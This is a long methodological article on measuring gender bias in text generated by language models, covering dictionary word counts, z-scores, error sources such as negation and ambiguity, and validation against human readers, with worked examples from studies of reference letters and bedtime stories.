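The difference d between the men's and the women's log-odds measures how strongly the word is associated with one gender. Because the imaginary text is the same for both, it pulls every difference towards zero, especially for words that are rare in the real texts. It also keeps the score finite for words that appear in only one gender's texts.

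The second part divides the difference by its standard error, which gives a z-score:

z = d / √(1/(y for men + a) + 1/(y for women + a))

The table shows this calculation for the two earlier words, with 8,000 real and 8,000 imaginary words for each gender. The rare word gets 2 imaginary uses and the common word 50.

| | Rare word | Common word |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uses for men and for women | 3 and 1 | 60 and 40 |
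| Odds ratio | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| Odds ratio with the prior | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| z-score without the prior | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| z-score with the prior | 0.7 | 1.4 |

The odds ratio ranks the rare word first, with or without the prior, and the z-score ranks the common word first. In the Senate speeches, z-scores with the prior replaced words like "the" and "you" in the Republican top twenty with "alive", "infant" and "brutal".

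The evaluator chooses how much imaginary text to add. More of it gives a more cautious list, and Monroe and colleagues used 500 words per party per day. Their method also doesn't set a cutoff between words that matter and words that don't, so the evaluator must choose one. For letters and stories, the evaluator should first delete names, pronouns and words like "actress". Otherwise these words will top the list, and they show only which gender the text is about.

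The standard error formula treats each use of a word as independent, so a single prompt can still push a word up the list. If one prompt about a ship produces "captain" forty times for sons, the word will get a high z-score. Counting how many different prompts produced a word is a quick way to check for this.

Fixed dictionaries and data-driven lists work best together. A dictionary provides the same measure for every model and is not fitted to the results, while the ranked words in a data-driven list can reveal differences the dictionary misses. The evaluator can choose the ranked words using half of the prompts and compute the log-rate ratio on the other half, so that the words are tested on texts that were not used to select them.

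## How a correctly counted word can mislead

Even when software counts every listed word correctly, the total can mislead, because a word may have a different meaning in the letter from the one it was listed for, or may describe someone other than the letter's subject. Generating more texts does not reduce this error, and the interval around a log-rate ratio does not account for it, because the interval reflects only chance variation in what the model writes.

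### How often a match is wrong

Schwartz, Eichstaedt and colleagues (2013), in *Choosing the Right Words*, measured how often words on LIWC's emotion lists convey the emotion they are counted for. They drew 1,000 Facebook posts, half containing a listed positive word and half a listed negative one. Three judges decided whether the sentence would convey less of the emotion without that word. A majority judged 70.4% of the matches correct (67.9% for positive words and 72.8% for negative ones). All three judges agreed on only 74% of the posts, and the standard was lenient, since "Happy New Year" counted as a correct use of "happy".

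One annotator then sorted 100 of the errors by cause. The printed counts add up to 104.

| Cause | Errors | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong sense of the word | 38 | "Play" for playing a video file |
| Wrong part of speech | 15 | "Play" for a theatre performance |
| Negation | 16 | "Don't be afraid to fail" |
| Wishing for the emotion | 6 | Wishing for time to play |
| Stem that matches an unrelated word | 5 | "Numb\*" matching "number" |
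| Other, including sarcasm and memes | 24 | |

Ambiguous words therefore caused about half of the errors. Negation, which VADER's rule tries to correct, caused about 15%.

The 70% figure doesn't apply to other texts. Schwartz and colleagues cite an earlier check of LIWC on posts to a breast cancer support group, in which only 31% of the matches conveyed the emotion. Reference letters contain fewer jokes than Facebook posts, but "supportive" and "competitive" can mislead in ways that "happy" can't, so an evaluator has to measure the error rate on the letters.

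### Errors that blur a gap and errors that create one

The harm from a 30% error rate depends on whether the errors fall equally on both genders. Suppose letters about women really have 20 communal words per 1,000 and letters about men have 16. The table adds different numbers of false matches to these rates.

| False matches per 1,000 words | Measured rate, women | Measured rate, men | Measured gap |
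| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 20 | 16 | Men 20% lower |
| 8 for both | 28 | 24 | Men 14% lower |
| 8 for women, 12 for men | 28 | 28 | None |
| 8 for women, 14 for men | 28 | 30 | Men 7% higher |

False matches that are equally common for both genders shrink the gap but can't reverse it. If they are more common for one gender, they can hide a gap, reverse it, or produce one where none exists. Missing the same share of relevant words for both genders, however, leaves the log-rate ratio unchanged.

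The evaluator should therefore label a separate sample of matches for each gender, because a single accuracy figure for all the letters is not enough. With 200 matches per gender and an accuracy of about 70%, each gender's accuracy figure has a margin of error of about six percentage points, which is small enough to detect the worst cases in the table but not the mild ones.

### Five causes

The next table sorts the errors that matter most for letters and stories. The direction of each error is a prediction and depends on what the model tends to write.

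| Cause | Example | Effect on the gender gap | Repair | Cost of the repair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Negation | "She is never arrogant" | Women seem colder if their letters deny faults more often | Drop or reverse words that follow "not" or "never" | Mishandles "not only brilliant" |
| Several senses | "He is the kind of leader we need" | Men seem warmer if "kind of" is more common in their letters | Remove ambiguous words | Loses many correct matches |
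| Another person | "She assists a brilliant surgeon" | Women get credit for the ability of the people they work for | Use a parser to tie each word to a person | Parsing errors and fewer matches |
| Topic or occupation | "She manages a care home" | Women seem more communal if the model gives them caring jobs | Delete topic words or compare within topics | Can hide a real difference in topics |
| Action with no listed word | "He rebuilt the laboratory after the flood" | Agency is too low for the gender whose deeds the model describes | Add verb lists or human readers | Verb lists have gaps, and readers are slow |

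A rule that checks the three preceding words for a negation, as VADER's does, catches "never arrogant" but misses "I have never in ten years known her to be arrogant". Counting the negated "arrogant" is wrong for a direction score, because the referee doesn't call her arrogant, but right for a prevalence score, because the referee chose to discuss her manner. If a model writes that women aren't arrogant but writes nothing similar about men, that difference is worth reporting. Deleting negated words would remove the evidence, while counting them in a separate column keeps it.

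For words with several senses, Schwartz and colleagues propose a score that needs no hand-labelled posts:

score = (share of uses in the commonest part of speech × share of those uses in the commonest sense)²

The score is a squared product because the word must have its most common meaning both on the list and in the text. If 80% of a word's uses are adjectives and 70% of those have that meaning, the score is (0.8 × 0.7)², or 0.31. Keeping only words that scored above 0.5 raised accuracy from 70.4% to 77.3%, which is 23% fewer errors per match. It also cut the matches from 1,000 to 471, and about 340 of the 529 lost matches were correct. A stricter cut-off of 0.9 left 237 matches and was slightly less accurate than 0.5, at 75.5%.

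Losing half the matches makes the standard error of a log-rate ratio about 1.4 times as large. That was acceptable for Schwartz and colleagues, who had millions of posts, and it is for generated letters, since an evaluator can produce twice as many. The greater risk is that the removed words matter to the comparison, as "leading" would if the model mostly used it to praise men. Computing the gap with and without the ambiguous words shows how much it depends on them.

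### Whom the word describes

A plain count includes every "brilliant" in a letter, no matter whom the word describes. Ayesh and colleagues avoided this problem in their collection of 1,633 rated posts by naming a target for each rating, so a post that mentions both Donald Trump and Barack Obama can have separate warmth and competence scores for each. Software can approximate this with a parser, a program that works out the grammatical relations between words in a sentence.

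The parser links an adjective to Anna if the adjective follows "is" and Anna is the subject, or if it modifies a noun that refers to her. It therefore links "warm" to Anna in "Anna is a warm colleague" but not in "Anna shares an office with a warm colleague".

Verbs carry more information, because they relate two people. In *Connotation Frames of Power and Agency in Modern Films* (2017), Sap, Prasetio and colleagues built two verb lists. The power list, with about 1,700 verbs, records who has authority over whom. The subject has the power in "X dominates Y", and the object has it in "X implores Y". The agency list, with about 2,000 verbs, describes only the subject. Someone who "assesses" things has more agency than someone who "accepts" them. Three crowd workers labelled each verb in a frame such as "X rescued Y", which kept gender out of the judgment.

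The workers who labelled the verbs often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.34 for power and 0.27 for agency. Most disagreements were between neighbouring labels, and rarely between opposite ones. The lists are also lopsided, with 78% of verbs labelled high in agency, so almost any active sentence raises the agency score, and differences in score between people depend on a minority of verbs.

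Sap and colleagues applied the lists to about 21,000 characters in 772 film scripts. Men were more often the subjects of high-agency verbs and of verbs that give the subject power, and women were more often the subjects of low-agency verbs. When a character's use of high-agency verbs was one standard deviation higher, the odds that the character was a woman were about 61% lower, after controlling for the amount of text.

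Riveter, a free Python package that Antoniak, Field and colleagues (2023), in *Riveter*, describe, turns these lists into a score for each person:

1. It groups the expressions that refer to the same person, such as "Anna", "she" and "my colleague". This step is called coreference resolution.
2. It parses each sentence to find the subject and object of every verb.
3. It reduces each verb to its base form and looks it up in the list.
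4. It gives the subject and the object a score of 1, 0 or −1 each, and averages the scores for each person.

As a test, Antoniak and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 85 stories about pairs with unequal power, such as a doctor and a patient. The more powerful roles had an average power score of 0.27 and the less powerful ones 0.04, but in some stories the less powerful role scored higher. In one, an interviewer named Paul "thanked Emily for her time and wished her luck", and the measure counts both verbs as giving power to Emily, the candidate. Antoniak and colleagues accept this as a sign that Emily has more power in the story, though many readers would say that Paul was being polite.

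Parsing also introduces errors. In *Pride and Prejudice*, Riveter treated "her eyes" as a weak character because people in the novel often fix their eyes on things. It also scored women as weak for "hearing" news, although overhearing a conversation is one of the few ways Austen's heroines get useful information.

Coverage is also a problem with short texts. For a comparison with the ready-made power list, *Contextual Affective Analysis* (2019) excluded anyone who appeared with fewer than three listed verbs, and a short reference letter might not reach three. Riveter outputs only the averages by default. *Framing War Across Languages* (2026) modified it to keep every verb with its subject, object and original sentence, and had native speakers of four languages check 50 of these extractions each. An evaluator of letters should do the same, and check letters about women and men separately,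 because a letter is harder to parse when "she" could be either the candidate or the referee.

### Topics and deeds

In biographies of athletes, "attack" and "defeat" describe the sport. Such topic words are mostly harmless if the prompt fixes the occupation, because they appear for both genders and only make the measured gap smaller.

Suppose instead that the model picks the topic, and writes about an injured kitten for a daughter and a pirate ship for a son. Deleting the words for nursing kittens, or comparing only stories with similar plots, would show whether the model describes girls more tenderly in the same story. But it would also leave part of the bias out of the measurement, because the gender cue caused the difference in plots. I would report the gap with and without these adjustments, since a parent will probably care more about the kitten and the ship than about the adjectives.

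What a text says people did is harder to score than its topic. In an example from Ayesh and colleagues, a post asks everyone who believes in a god to leave so that the meeting can continue "for the grown ups only". Raters gave religious people the lowest possible scores for sociability and competence, though the post contains no insult that a dictionary could list. Praise can also be implied. If a model writes one letter describing what James built and another calling Anna talented, a word count will score Anna higher on ability, although many committees would prefer James's letter. Verb lists capture some of this implied praise, but even people find implied competence hard to judge. Agreement among Ayesh and colleagues' raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.60 for trust and only 0.30 for competence.

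### Praise that narrows the role

An evaluator can count a word in the right sense, for the right person, and still draw the wrong conclusion from it. Peter Glick and Susan Fiske's theory of ambivalent sexism (1996) explains how. It distinguishes hostile sexism, the resentment of women who seek power, from benevolent sexism, the admiration of women as caring, pure or beautiful and in need of men's protection. The admiration may be sincere, but it rewards women for keeping to a limited role.

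Praise for kindness or beauty raises warmth and valence scores, so women may score higher because the text stereotypes them. Regard classifiers have the same limitation.

Cheng, Durmus and Jurafsky (2023), in *Marked Personas*, looked for pleasant stereotypes of this kind. They gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 prompts such as "Imagine you are an Asian woman. Describe yourself", and collected 2,700 descriptions covering five racial or ethnic groups and three genders. GPT-4 described an Asian woman with a petite frame that is "both elegant and unassuming", and a white man whose pale skin reddens in the sun if he forgets his sunscreen.

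The first test counted words from a fixed list of stereotypes about Black and white people. The models used more of the listed words than human writers given the same task, but only pleasant ones such as "tall" and "athletic", never "violent" or "lazy". The list also failed to distinguish the groups in GPT-3.5's output, where descriptions of white people contained more of the words listed as Black stereotypes than descriptions of Black people did.

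Cheng and colleagues then dropped the list and looked for words that distinguished each group from a default group, using Monroe and colleagues' z-scores with a cut-off of 1.96. For women the default was men, and for Black women a word had to stand out against both men and white people. They found narratives of strength and resilience, and the word "independent", which appeared only in descriptions of women. An agency dictionary would count "independent" in women's favour. Cheng and colleagues argue that such anti-stereotypes still reinforce the norm. Mentioning independence only for women suggests that it is taken for granted in men.

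The models are from 2022 and 2023, so the particular words are out of date. The prompts also made stereotypes more likely, because they gave the model nothing to write about except race and gender. But a current model can produce the same kind of pleasant stereotype, and scoring it with a dictionary would be misleading in the same way.

One simple check is to count the letters that contain no ability words. Suppose ten letters for men and ten for women each contain 20 ability words in total. Each man's letter has two, while five of the women's letters have four each and the other five have none. The rates are identical, but half of the women would have letters that never say they are good at their jobs. The check works only for letters of similar length, since a short letter is more likely to have no matches by chance. A separate list of appearance words would catch the praise for beauty.

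### Characters who are missing

Comparing texts about women with texts about men cannot show that a model rarely writes about women. In *Neutrality Bites*, Finkley, Li and Walsh (2026) had six models continue a story in which an animal of unstated gender says it must go somewhere, such as a river or a farm. Coreference software found the pronouns that referred to the animal, and its labels closely matched the researchers' own on 200 stories.

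Of 23,800 stories, 40.6% had a male animal and 2.2% a female one. The rest used "it" or repeated the animal's name. Bears were female in 8 of 3,400 stories, and more than half of all the female animals were cats. The few female animals could score the same as the male ones on a dictionary's words for bravery and kindness, and the result would look fair. A test whose prompts specify a daughter or a son would also miss the problem, because the prompts supply the gender that the model would otherwise leave out.

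In an earlier survey, 1,327 people continued nearly the same story, and 13.4% of them made the animal female. Finkley and colleagues conclude that the models did so six times less often. But the survey used only the river story, and the models made the animal female in 2.8% of their river stories, so the difference is closer to a factor of five. The respondents were also readers of a data journalism site, who may not write like everyone else.

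In UW News' *AI models nearly erase female characters when they write kids stories* (2026), Melanie Walsh, the study's senior author, suggests that developers have nearly erased female animals by using neutral wording to avoid gender bias. She presents this as a hypothesis because outsiders can't see how the companies trained their models. The study's figures give it mixed support.

| Model | Neutral or no pronoun | Female share of the gendered animals |
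| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo 3 | 85% | 22% |
| Mistral Medium 3.1 | 72% | 1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 57% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 36% | 3% |
| GPT-5.1 | 33% | 3% |
| People | 47% | 25% |

Apart from Mistral, the more neutral models were less lopsided when they did choose a gender. Neutral wording reduces the number of both female and male animals, so it can't by itself explain why nearly all the gendered animals are male. An evaluator should report both columns, because a model could improve on one and get worse on the other.

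### Simpler and less formal replies

Texts can also differ in style while their tone words stay much the same. *It's How You Ask*, from Johns Hopkins University, took 427 real requests for emails, job applications and resignation letters, and had GPT-4 rewrite each in two styles. One style was direct and plain, and the other used features that linguists have found more often in women's writing, such as "maybe", "isn't it?", "we" and "lovely". Both versions asked for the same document, so the comparison is between users' writing styles.

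Replies to the woman-associated style were generally easier to read and used shorter words, though this varied among the four models. GPT-4's replies to that style were also less formal, on a measure that rises with nouns and falls with verbs and pronouns. Its emails scored 60.2 against 63.1, and its job applications 66.0 against 67.7. The result for the 27 resignation letters is unclear, because the main text gives a p-value of 0.033 and the appendix gives 0.239.

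Word counts would have missed this or suggested the opposite. The "clout" score, which compares confident words with tentative ones, did not differ significantly for any type of document. Expressive adjectives were more common in replies to the woman-associated style, at 0.61 per job application against 0.44, so a valence score could easily have been higher for those replies.

Readability and formality scores are easy to add, but they need interpretation. In a second run, which also varied the name under the letter, the reading level of job applications fell from about grade 13.7 to 13.3. Few employers would notice that difference, and a simpler email may be a better one. GPT-4 also compared 105 pairs of replies for which writer seemed more competent. It usually picked neither, but it chose the reply to the direct style 25 times and the other reply 11 times.

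Some of the difference may come from GPT-4 exaggerating how women write when it rewrote the prompts. Human raters scored the woman-associated prompts 3.35 out of 5 for realism, compared with 4.33 for the direct ones. One woman-associated prompt asks for a visa letter "if it's not too much trouble" and then for a second version "if it's okay with you".

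## Checking the counts against human readers

Ambiguous words, negation and praise for someone else's work can all make a word count differ from a reader's impression of the same text. The size of the difference varies between letters and stories and between models, so the evaluator needs people to read some of the texts.

### A validation procedure

Suppose an evaluator has counted agentic words in several thousand matched pairs of texts. A reasonable check goes like this:

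1. Write down the quality the count should measure, in words a reader can apply.
2. Choose pairs from across the range of count differences, including some with almost no difference.
3. Remove names, pronouns and other signs of gender where the text still makes sense without them, and shuffle which text comes first.
4. Have at least three people rate each pair independently, without seeing the counts.
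5. Work out how well the raters agree on each quality.
6. Combine their ratings and correlate them with the count differences.

The exact wording in step 1 matters because a count that covers every character can be expected to match answers to "How much initiative is there in the story?" but not to "How much initiative does the main character show?"

If the evaluator picks pairs at random, most will have similar counts, and the raters will have little to tell apart. To test the dictionary more fairly, the evaluator can sort the pairs into five bands by count difference and draw the same number from each. This will also make the correlation higher than in a random sample, because extreme pairs are easier to rank. The evaluator should report which kind of sample was used.

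Hiding each child's gender keeps the raters' own stereotypes out of the ratings. A rater who expects boys to be bold may find boldness in a son's story that isn't there, and the ratings would then agree with a stereotyped count because of the rater's bias rather than the story's content. Asking raters afterwards to guess each child's gender shows whether the masking worked. It can't always work, since the plot itself may suggest the child's gender, as in a story about a princess.

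### Agreement on single texts and agreement on the gap

The correlation in step 6 shows whether the count ranks pairs in the same order as readers do. An evaluator usually wants to know instead whether the average gender difference in the counts matches the average difference readers perceive, and a dictionary can pass either test while failing the other.

This invented example tests two dictionaries on four pairs of stories, each with a daughter's story and a son's. Readers rate each pair from −2 (the daughter's story is much more agentic) to 2 (the son's is). The counts are agentic words per 1,000 in the son's story minus those in the daughter's.

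| | Dictionary P: readers | Dictionary P: count | Dictionary Q: readers | Dictionary Q: count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair 1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Pair 2 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Pair 3 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Pair 4 | 1 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 0 | 4 | 0.5 | 3 |
| Correlation | 1.0 | | 0 | |

Dictionary P ranks the pairs perfectly, but it yields a gap of four words per 1,000 where readers see none. This could happen if the list included "captain" and the model put a captain in every son's story without making anyone act more boldly. Dictionary Q is useless for ranking pairs, yet its average has the same direction as the readers' average. (With a correlation of zero, that could also be luck.)

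Only the comparison of averages bears directly on gender bias. Researchers more often report the correlation, partly because it needs fewer pairs.

### How unreliable ratings cap the correlation

A low correlation can be the readers' fault. Treat each rating as the quality a perfectly consistent reader would see plus random error. Reliability is the share of the variation in ratings that is not error. If the error has nothing to do with the count, then

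observed correlation = correlation with the error-free rating × √reliability

Even if a word count is perfect, its correlation with readers' ratings can't exceed the square root of the ratings' reliability. In the obituaries that Nicolas and colleagues used, readers' average ratings of assertiveness had a reliability of 0.28, so no dictionary's counts could have correlated with them above 0.53. For ability, the reliability was 0.51 and the limit was 0.71.

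Adding raters raises the limit. If a single rater has reliability ρ, the average of k raters has

reliability = kρ / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, two readers with a combined reliability of 0.28 each have a reliability of about 0.16, and it would take around 20 such readers to reach 0.80. Making the question clearer is usually an easier way to raise reliability than adding 18 more readers.

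Correcting the correlation for unreliable ratings doesn't make the count any better, and it can't remove an error that all the readers share.

### Word counts in 62,873 bedtime stories

Muthukumarana and colleagues used both word counts and a human check in their study of bedtime stories. They asked 16 models, from Llama 3.2 with one billion parameters to Claude Sonnet 4.6, to write stories for a daughter or a son. They kept 62,873 stories and compared the 62,711 whose prompt also produced a valid story for the other gender. They counted words for agency and communion with the Big Two dictionaries, four trait facets with the lists from Nicolas and colleagues, and career and family with the short lists from Caliskan, Bryson and Narayanan. The software skipped words that followed a negation.

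| Category | Per 1,000 words, daughters | Per 1,000 words, sons | Adjusted difference for sons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agency | 32.14 | 34.88 | +8.5% |
| Communion | 49.33 | 46.00 | −6.7% |
| High ability | 21.08 | 23.82 | +13.0% |
| High assertiveness | 16.45 | 19.56 | +18.9% |
| High sociability | 37.77 | 32.31 | −14.4% |
| High morality | 30.67 | 31.20 | +1.7% |
| Family | 4.99 | 4.81 | −3.7% |
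| Career | 0.017 | 0.037 | +112.4% |

The percentages come from log-rate ratios adjusted for the prompt, and none of the intervals includes zero. The interval for agency runs from about 7.8% to 9.3%.

When Muthukumarana and colleagues pooled the models, stories for sons had more agency words and fewer communion words for all 12 narrators and all 35 countries. The size of the difference varied a lot. The agency gap was 0.4% when the prompt mentioned the Philippines and 16% when it mentioned Iran. Sociable words were 11% less frequent for sons with a female narrator and 18% with a male one.

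The ratio of agency to communion words was 16.3% higher for sons overall. It was higher in all 15 models that returned enough valid stories, and the difference was statistically significant in all but Mistral 7B, where it was 2.5%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap, at 49%. GPT-4.1's gap came almost entirely from fewer communion words for sons, and Gemma 3 12B's from more agency words.

Low-morality words, such as those for cheating or cruelty, were 19% more frequent for sons, a far larger difference than the 1.7% for high-morality words. Either more villains or naughtier heroes in the sons' stories would explain this, but the counts can't distinguish between the two.

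The career result has the largest percentage in the table but the least evidence. The eight words on the career list occurred only 320 times in the corpus, roughly 100 times for daughters and 220 times for sons, and three models never used any of them. The difference is probably real, since its interval runs from 65% to 174%, but almost no stories for either gender contain a career word.

The agency gap also sounds larger as a percentage than it would feel to a parent. A daughter's story averages about 6.0 agency words and a son's about 6.5, a difference of one word in every two stories. For communion words, the averages are about 9.2 for daughters and 8.6 for sons.

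### Three readers and fifty pairs

Muthukumarana and colleagues had three people read 50 matched pairs of stories and compare the two stories in each pair on agency, communion, ability, work and family. The raters used a five-point scale from "Story A much more" to "Story B much more". They were told to read both stories in full and judge what the characters did, not individual keywords or the quality of the writing. All three were 18 to 25 years old, spoke Sinhala as their first language and English fluently, and had backgrounds in engineering.

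They agreed well. Krippendorff's alpha was between 0.758 and 0.797 for agency, communion, ability and family. It was 0.850 for career, but that figure is based on only 13 pairs.

Muthukumarana and colleagues then compared the median of the three ratings with the difference in word rates. They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares how the two measures rank the pairs and ignores the size of the gaps between ranked pairs. The table's intervals for agency, family and ability are approximated from the number of pairs. The published intervals for these three also include zero.

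| Quality | Correlation between counts and readers | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Communion | 0.672 | 0.47 to 0.81 |
| Agency | 0.249 | −0.03 to 0.49 |
| Family | 0.120 | −0.16 to 0.39 |
| Ability | 0.044 | −0.24 to 0.32 |
| Agency minus communion | 0.492 | 0.24 to 0.68 |

They couldn't test the career list, because it produced two matches in all 100 stories.

Disagreement among the readers can't explain the low correlations. If we take alpha as the reliability of one rater, the Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of about 0.9 for three raters together, which caps the correlation at roughly 0.95. Correcting for this would raise the correlation for agency from 0.25 to 0.26.

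A likelier explanation is that stories convey some qualities in adjectives and others in events. A writer who wants a kind character tends to use words like "kind", "shared" and "together", which are easy to list. The raters judged ability by demonstrated skill, effective planning and successful problem solving. A girl who works out how to get a goat across a river meets all three criteria without the story calling her clever. If this is right, the ability dictionary should do better on reference letters, where the writer has to state the candidate's abilities. The correlation of 0.39 for ability in the obituaries is consistent with this.

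Agency minus communion correlates with the readers' judgments, a result Muthukumarana and colleagues call exploratory. Because communion is half of that score, the score would correlate with those judgments even if the agency count added only noise. The combined correlation is lower than the one for communion alone, though the intervals overlap.

They also gave the 50 pairs and the same criteria to a language-model judge, GPT Astra-6. On the four well-covered qualities, its agreement with the readers' median, measured by weighted kappa, was between 0.184 and 0.359. Weighted kappa is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, with partial credit for near misses. The readers' agreement with each other was measured by alpha, a different statistic, but it was much higher, so the judge could not have replaced the human raters on these stories.

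### What fifty pairs can establish

Fifty pairs were enough to show that the communion count correlates with something readers notice. Some pairs came from the same combination of model, narrator and country, but keeping only one pair per combination left 37 pairs and a correlation of 0.598, still clearly above zero.

The sample was too small to show much about the agency dictionary. The true correlation could be zero or close to 0.5, so the non-significant result doesn't mean that the dictionary failed. A correlation of 0.249 is unsurprising for a dictionary that works modestly, given that the assertiveness list scored 0.29 on 500 obituaries. An 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 would require about 125 pairs. The ability dictionary did worse, because even the top of its interval is below its score on the obituaries.

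The check covers only the ranking of pairs. Muthukumarana and colleagues don't report whether the readers found the sons' stories more agentic on average, and fifty pairs would be unlikely to show it. If agency words occur at random, the difference between two stories with about six agency words each has a standard deviation of about 3.5 words, while the average gap is half a word. The daughter's story would therefore have more agency words than the son's in nearly 40% of pairs. Across 50 pairs, the standard error of the average gap would be 0.5 words, as large as the gap. Detecting the gap reliably in the counts would take about 380 pairs. Human ratings would need a similar number if the gap readers perceive is equally small compared with the variation between pairs.

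The study also doesn't report whether the readers could see which story was for the daughter. Three young engineers in Sri Lanka may notice different things from a grandmother in Mexico, though nothing in the study suggests which way their judgments would differ.

### Dictionaries against coders, crowds and trained models

Dictionaries normally agree only weakly with human readers on single texts. Van Atteveldt and colleagues (2021), in *The Validity of Sentiment Analysis*, compared how well trained coders, crowd workers, many dictionaries and several kinds of machine learning judged the tone of Dutch economic headlines. Trained coders and crowd workers did best. Machine learning, especially deep learning, did worse than people but much better than the dictionaries, none of which came close to acceptable validity.

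A headline may contain only one relevant word from a dictionary, or none, but a full article is more likely to mix good and bad news. *What's the Tone?*, a related study of Dutch economic news, found that dictionaries agreed no better with human coders on headlines than on full articles. Having relevant words on the list did help, and a small list made for the topic did as well as the large established ones. This is a good reason to spend a few hours improving the dictionary before paying for more texts.

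Both studies predate current language models, so their ranking of the machine methods is out of date, though the dictionaries have changed much less. The findings also concern tone in Dutch news, and the communion result shows that a dictionary can perform fairly well when measuring a different quality in a different kind of text. Van Atteveldt and colleagues recommend validating every automatic method before using it, and the spread from 0.044 to 0.672 within one set of stories supports that advice.

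### Whether large numbers rescue a weak count

Defenders of dictionaries accept most of this but reply that nobody should use them on single texts. Wahle, Vishnubhotla and colleagues (2025) argue in *Affect, Body, Cognition, Demographics, and Emotion* that a trained model will judge the anger in one post more accurately than a dictionary. However, they consider the share of angry words a valid measure of how anger on American Twitter changed over a decade, and call dictionaries "comparable and sufficient" for analysis at that scale.

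The arithmetic behind this is the Spearman-Brown formula again, with texts in place of raters. Suppose all the texts in a group share the same underlying level of agency, and the count for a single text has a correlation of r with that level. If the errors are independent, the average over n texts has a correlation of

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)r²)

| Correlation for one text | Average of 100 texts | Average of 1,000 | Average of 10,000 |
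| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| 0.044 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.98 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

On these assumptions, the agency dictionary would be excellent over a few hundred stories, and even the ability dictionary would be usable over thousands. (A correlation of zero stays at zero, and zero is inside the interval for both.)

There is good evidence that averaging can work like this. Teodorescu and Mohammad, in *Evaluating Emotion Arcs Across Languages*, used 18 datasets in nine languages to test how well dictionaries track emotion over time. The dictionaries were markedly poor on single texts. But according to *Emotion Granularity from Text* (2024), which builds on this work, averages over 100 or more texts followed the human-labelled curve with an accuracy of 0.9 or higher. Similarly, the earlier *Towards a science of human stories* (2017) uses a rule of thumb that a meaningful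 dictionary score needs at least 10,000 words, which is more than fifty bedtime stories. By that standard, single pairs contain too little text for the method to work.

So the weak correlations on single pairs don't refute the 8.5% gap. But this holds only if the errors are independent of gender. False matches that are more common in stories for sons, such as the captains that dictionary P counts, distort the gap no matter how many stories the evaluator adds.

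The evidence on emotion over time is weakest when applied to comparisons between texts for sons and texts for daughters. One month of tweets contains much the same slang and jokes as the next, so misleading words add about the same amount to each month's score and cancel out when the months are compared. Texts for sons and daughters may contain different misleading words, so the errors may not cancel out.

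### Where averaging made the result worse

Jaidka, Giorgi and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating geographic subjective well-being from Twitter*, tested dictionaries against an unusually good standard, 1.73 million answers to a Gallup survey on well-being. They scored more than a billion tweets from 2009 to 2015 and compared the average scores for 1,208 US counties with the survey answers.

People in counties whose tweets had more positive words tended to be less satisfied with life. The correlation was −0.21 for LIWC's list of positive emotion words and −0.27 for LabMT, a list of about 10,000 common words rated for happiness. There were over a billion tweets, so a lack of data can't explain the result.

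A few very common words caused the problem. "Lol", "love" and "good" made up about a quarter of the matches on LIWC's positive list, and people used them more in poorer and less happy counties. Many of the misleading words were more frequent in the South and Southeast. Some negative words, such as "frustrating" and "embarrassing", were more common in happier counties. Jaidka and colleagues suggest that older and better educated people use these words more.

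Removing three words from the LIWC list changed its correlation with happiness from −0.13 to 0.13. Removing 15 words from LabMT changed its correlation from −0.07 to 0.16. Weighting the samples to match the census made little difference, and neither did comparing counties only within the same state. Controlling for income and education shrank most of the correlations, which fits the explanation that word use differs by social class.

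Jaidka and colleagues also ran the comparison on 2,321 individual Facebook users. The LIWC list had a correlation of 0.04 with well-being, which is negligible but in the expected direction. Averaging over whole counties produced a stronger correlation, but it reflected regional style and was in the opposite direction.

LIWC's list of negative words did give results in the expected direction, as did a positive list limited to less ambiguous words. Models trained on rated sentences or on people's survey answers always did. The highest correlations, 0.51 to 0.64, came from models trained on the county survey data itself, which gave them an advantage over the dictionaries.

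Generated letters differ from tweets in ways that favour the dictionaries. Jaidka and colleagues inferred how people felt from how they wrote. A tweet full of "lol" may well read as cheerful even if its author is miserable, so part of the failure comes from using the text to judge the writer's feelings. An evaluator of letters only wants to know how the text reads. Matched texts also come from one model, so they can't differ by the writer's region or class, though a model may still write to daughters and sons in different styles.

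The case shows that even a large sample doesn't make a dictionary trustworthy. As a quick check, the evaluator can list the ten words with the most matches, remove them one at a time, and recompute the gap each time. If the agency gap in the bedtime stories depends on two or three words, the evaluator should read those words in context before reporting the 8.5%.

### Testing the gap itself

High accuracy on single texts doesn't prevent this kind of error either. TeBlunthuis, Hase and Chan (2023), in *Misclassification in Automated Content Analysis Causes Bias in Regression*, tested Perspective, a widely used classifier of toxic comments, on 448,000 comments that people had also labelled. Perspective was right 92% of the time, but it was more likely to mislabel a comment as toxic if the writer mentioned their race or ethnicity. In a regression using Perspective's labels, toxic comments received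 slightly fewer likes, but this relationship disappeared when TeBlunthuis and colleagues used the human labels. They say the argument applies to dictionaries too.

Their review of 48 studies that used trained classifiers found that 85% reported accuracy figures such as precision or recall, but only one corrected its results for the errors. They recommend also using a small human-labelled sample to learn how the automatic scores go wrong and for whom, then adjusting the estimate for the full set with a statistical model. In their simulations, their method worked whether the errors were random or depended on the groups being compared. It is designed for categories, so an evaluator with word counts would first have to sort the pairs into groups such as "more agentic for the son", "more agentic for the daughter" and "about equal".

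A more direct approach is to have readers measure the gap on a random sample of pairs, because a sample chosen for its extreme counts would distort the average. The readers rate each pair with gender hidden, and the evaluator checks whether the average rating differs from zero in the same direction as the counts. If three readers each spend three minutes on each of 400 pairs of bedtime stories, the reading takes 60 hours in total, which is a lot for a student project but not for a company whose model tells stories to children every night.

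## Comparing the scores with sentiment and regard classifiers

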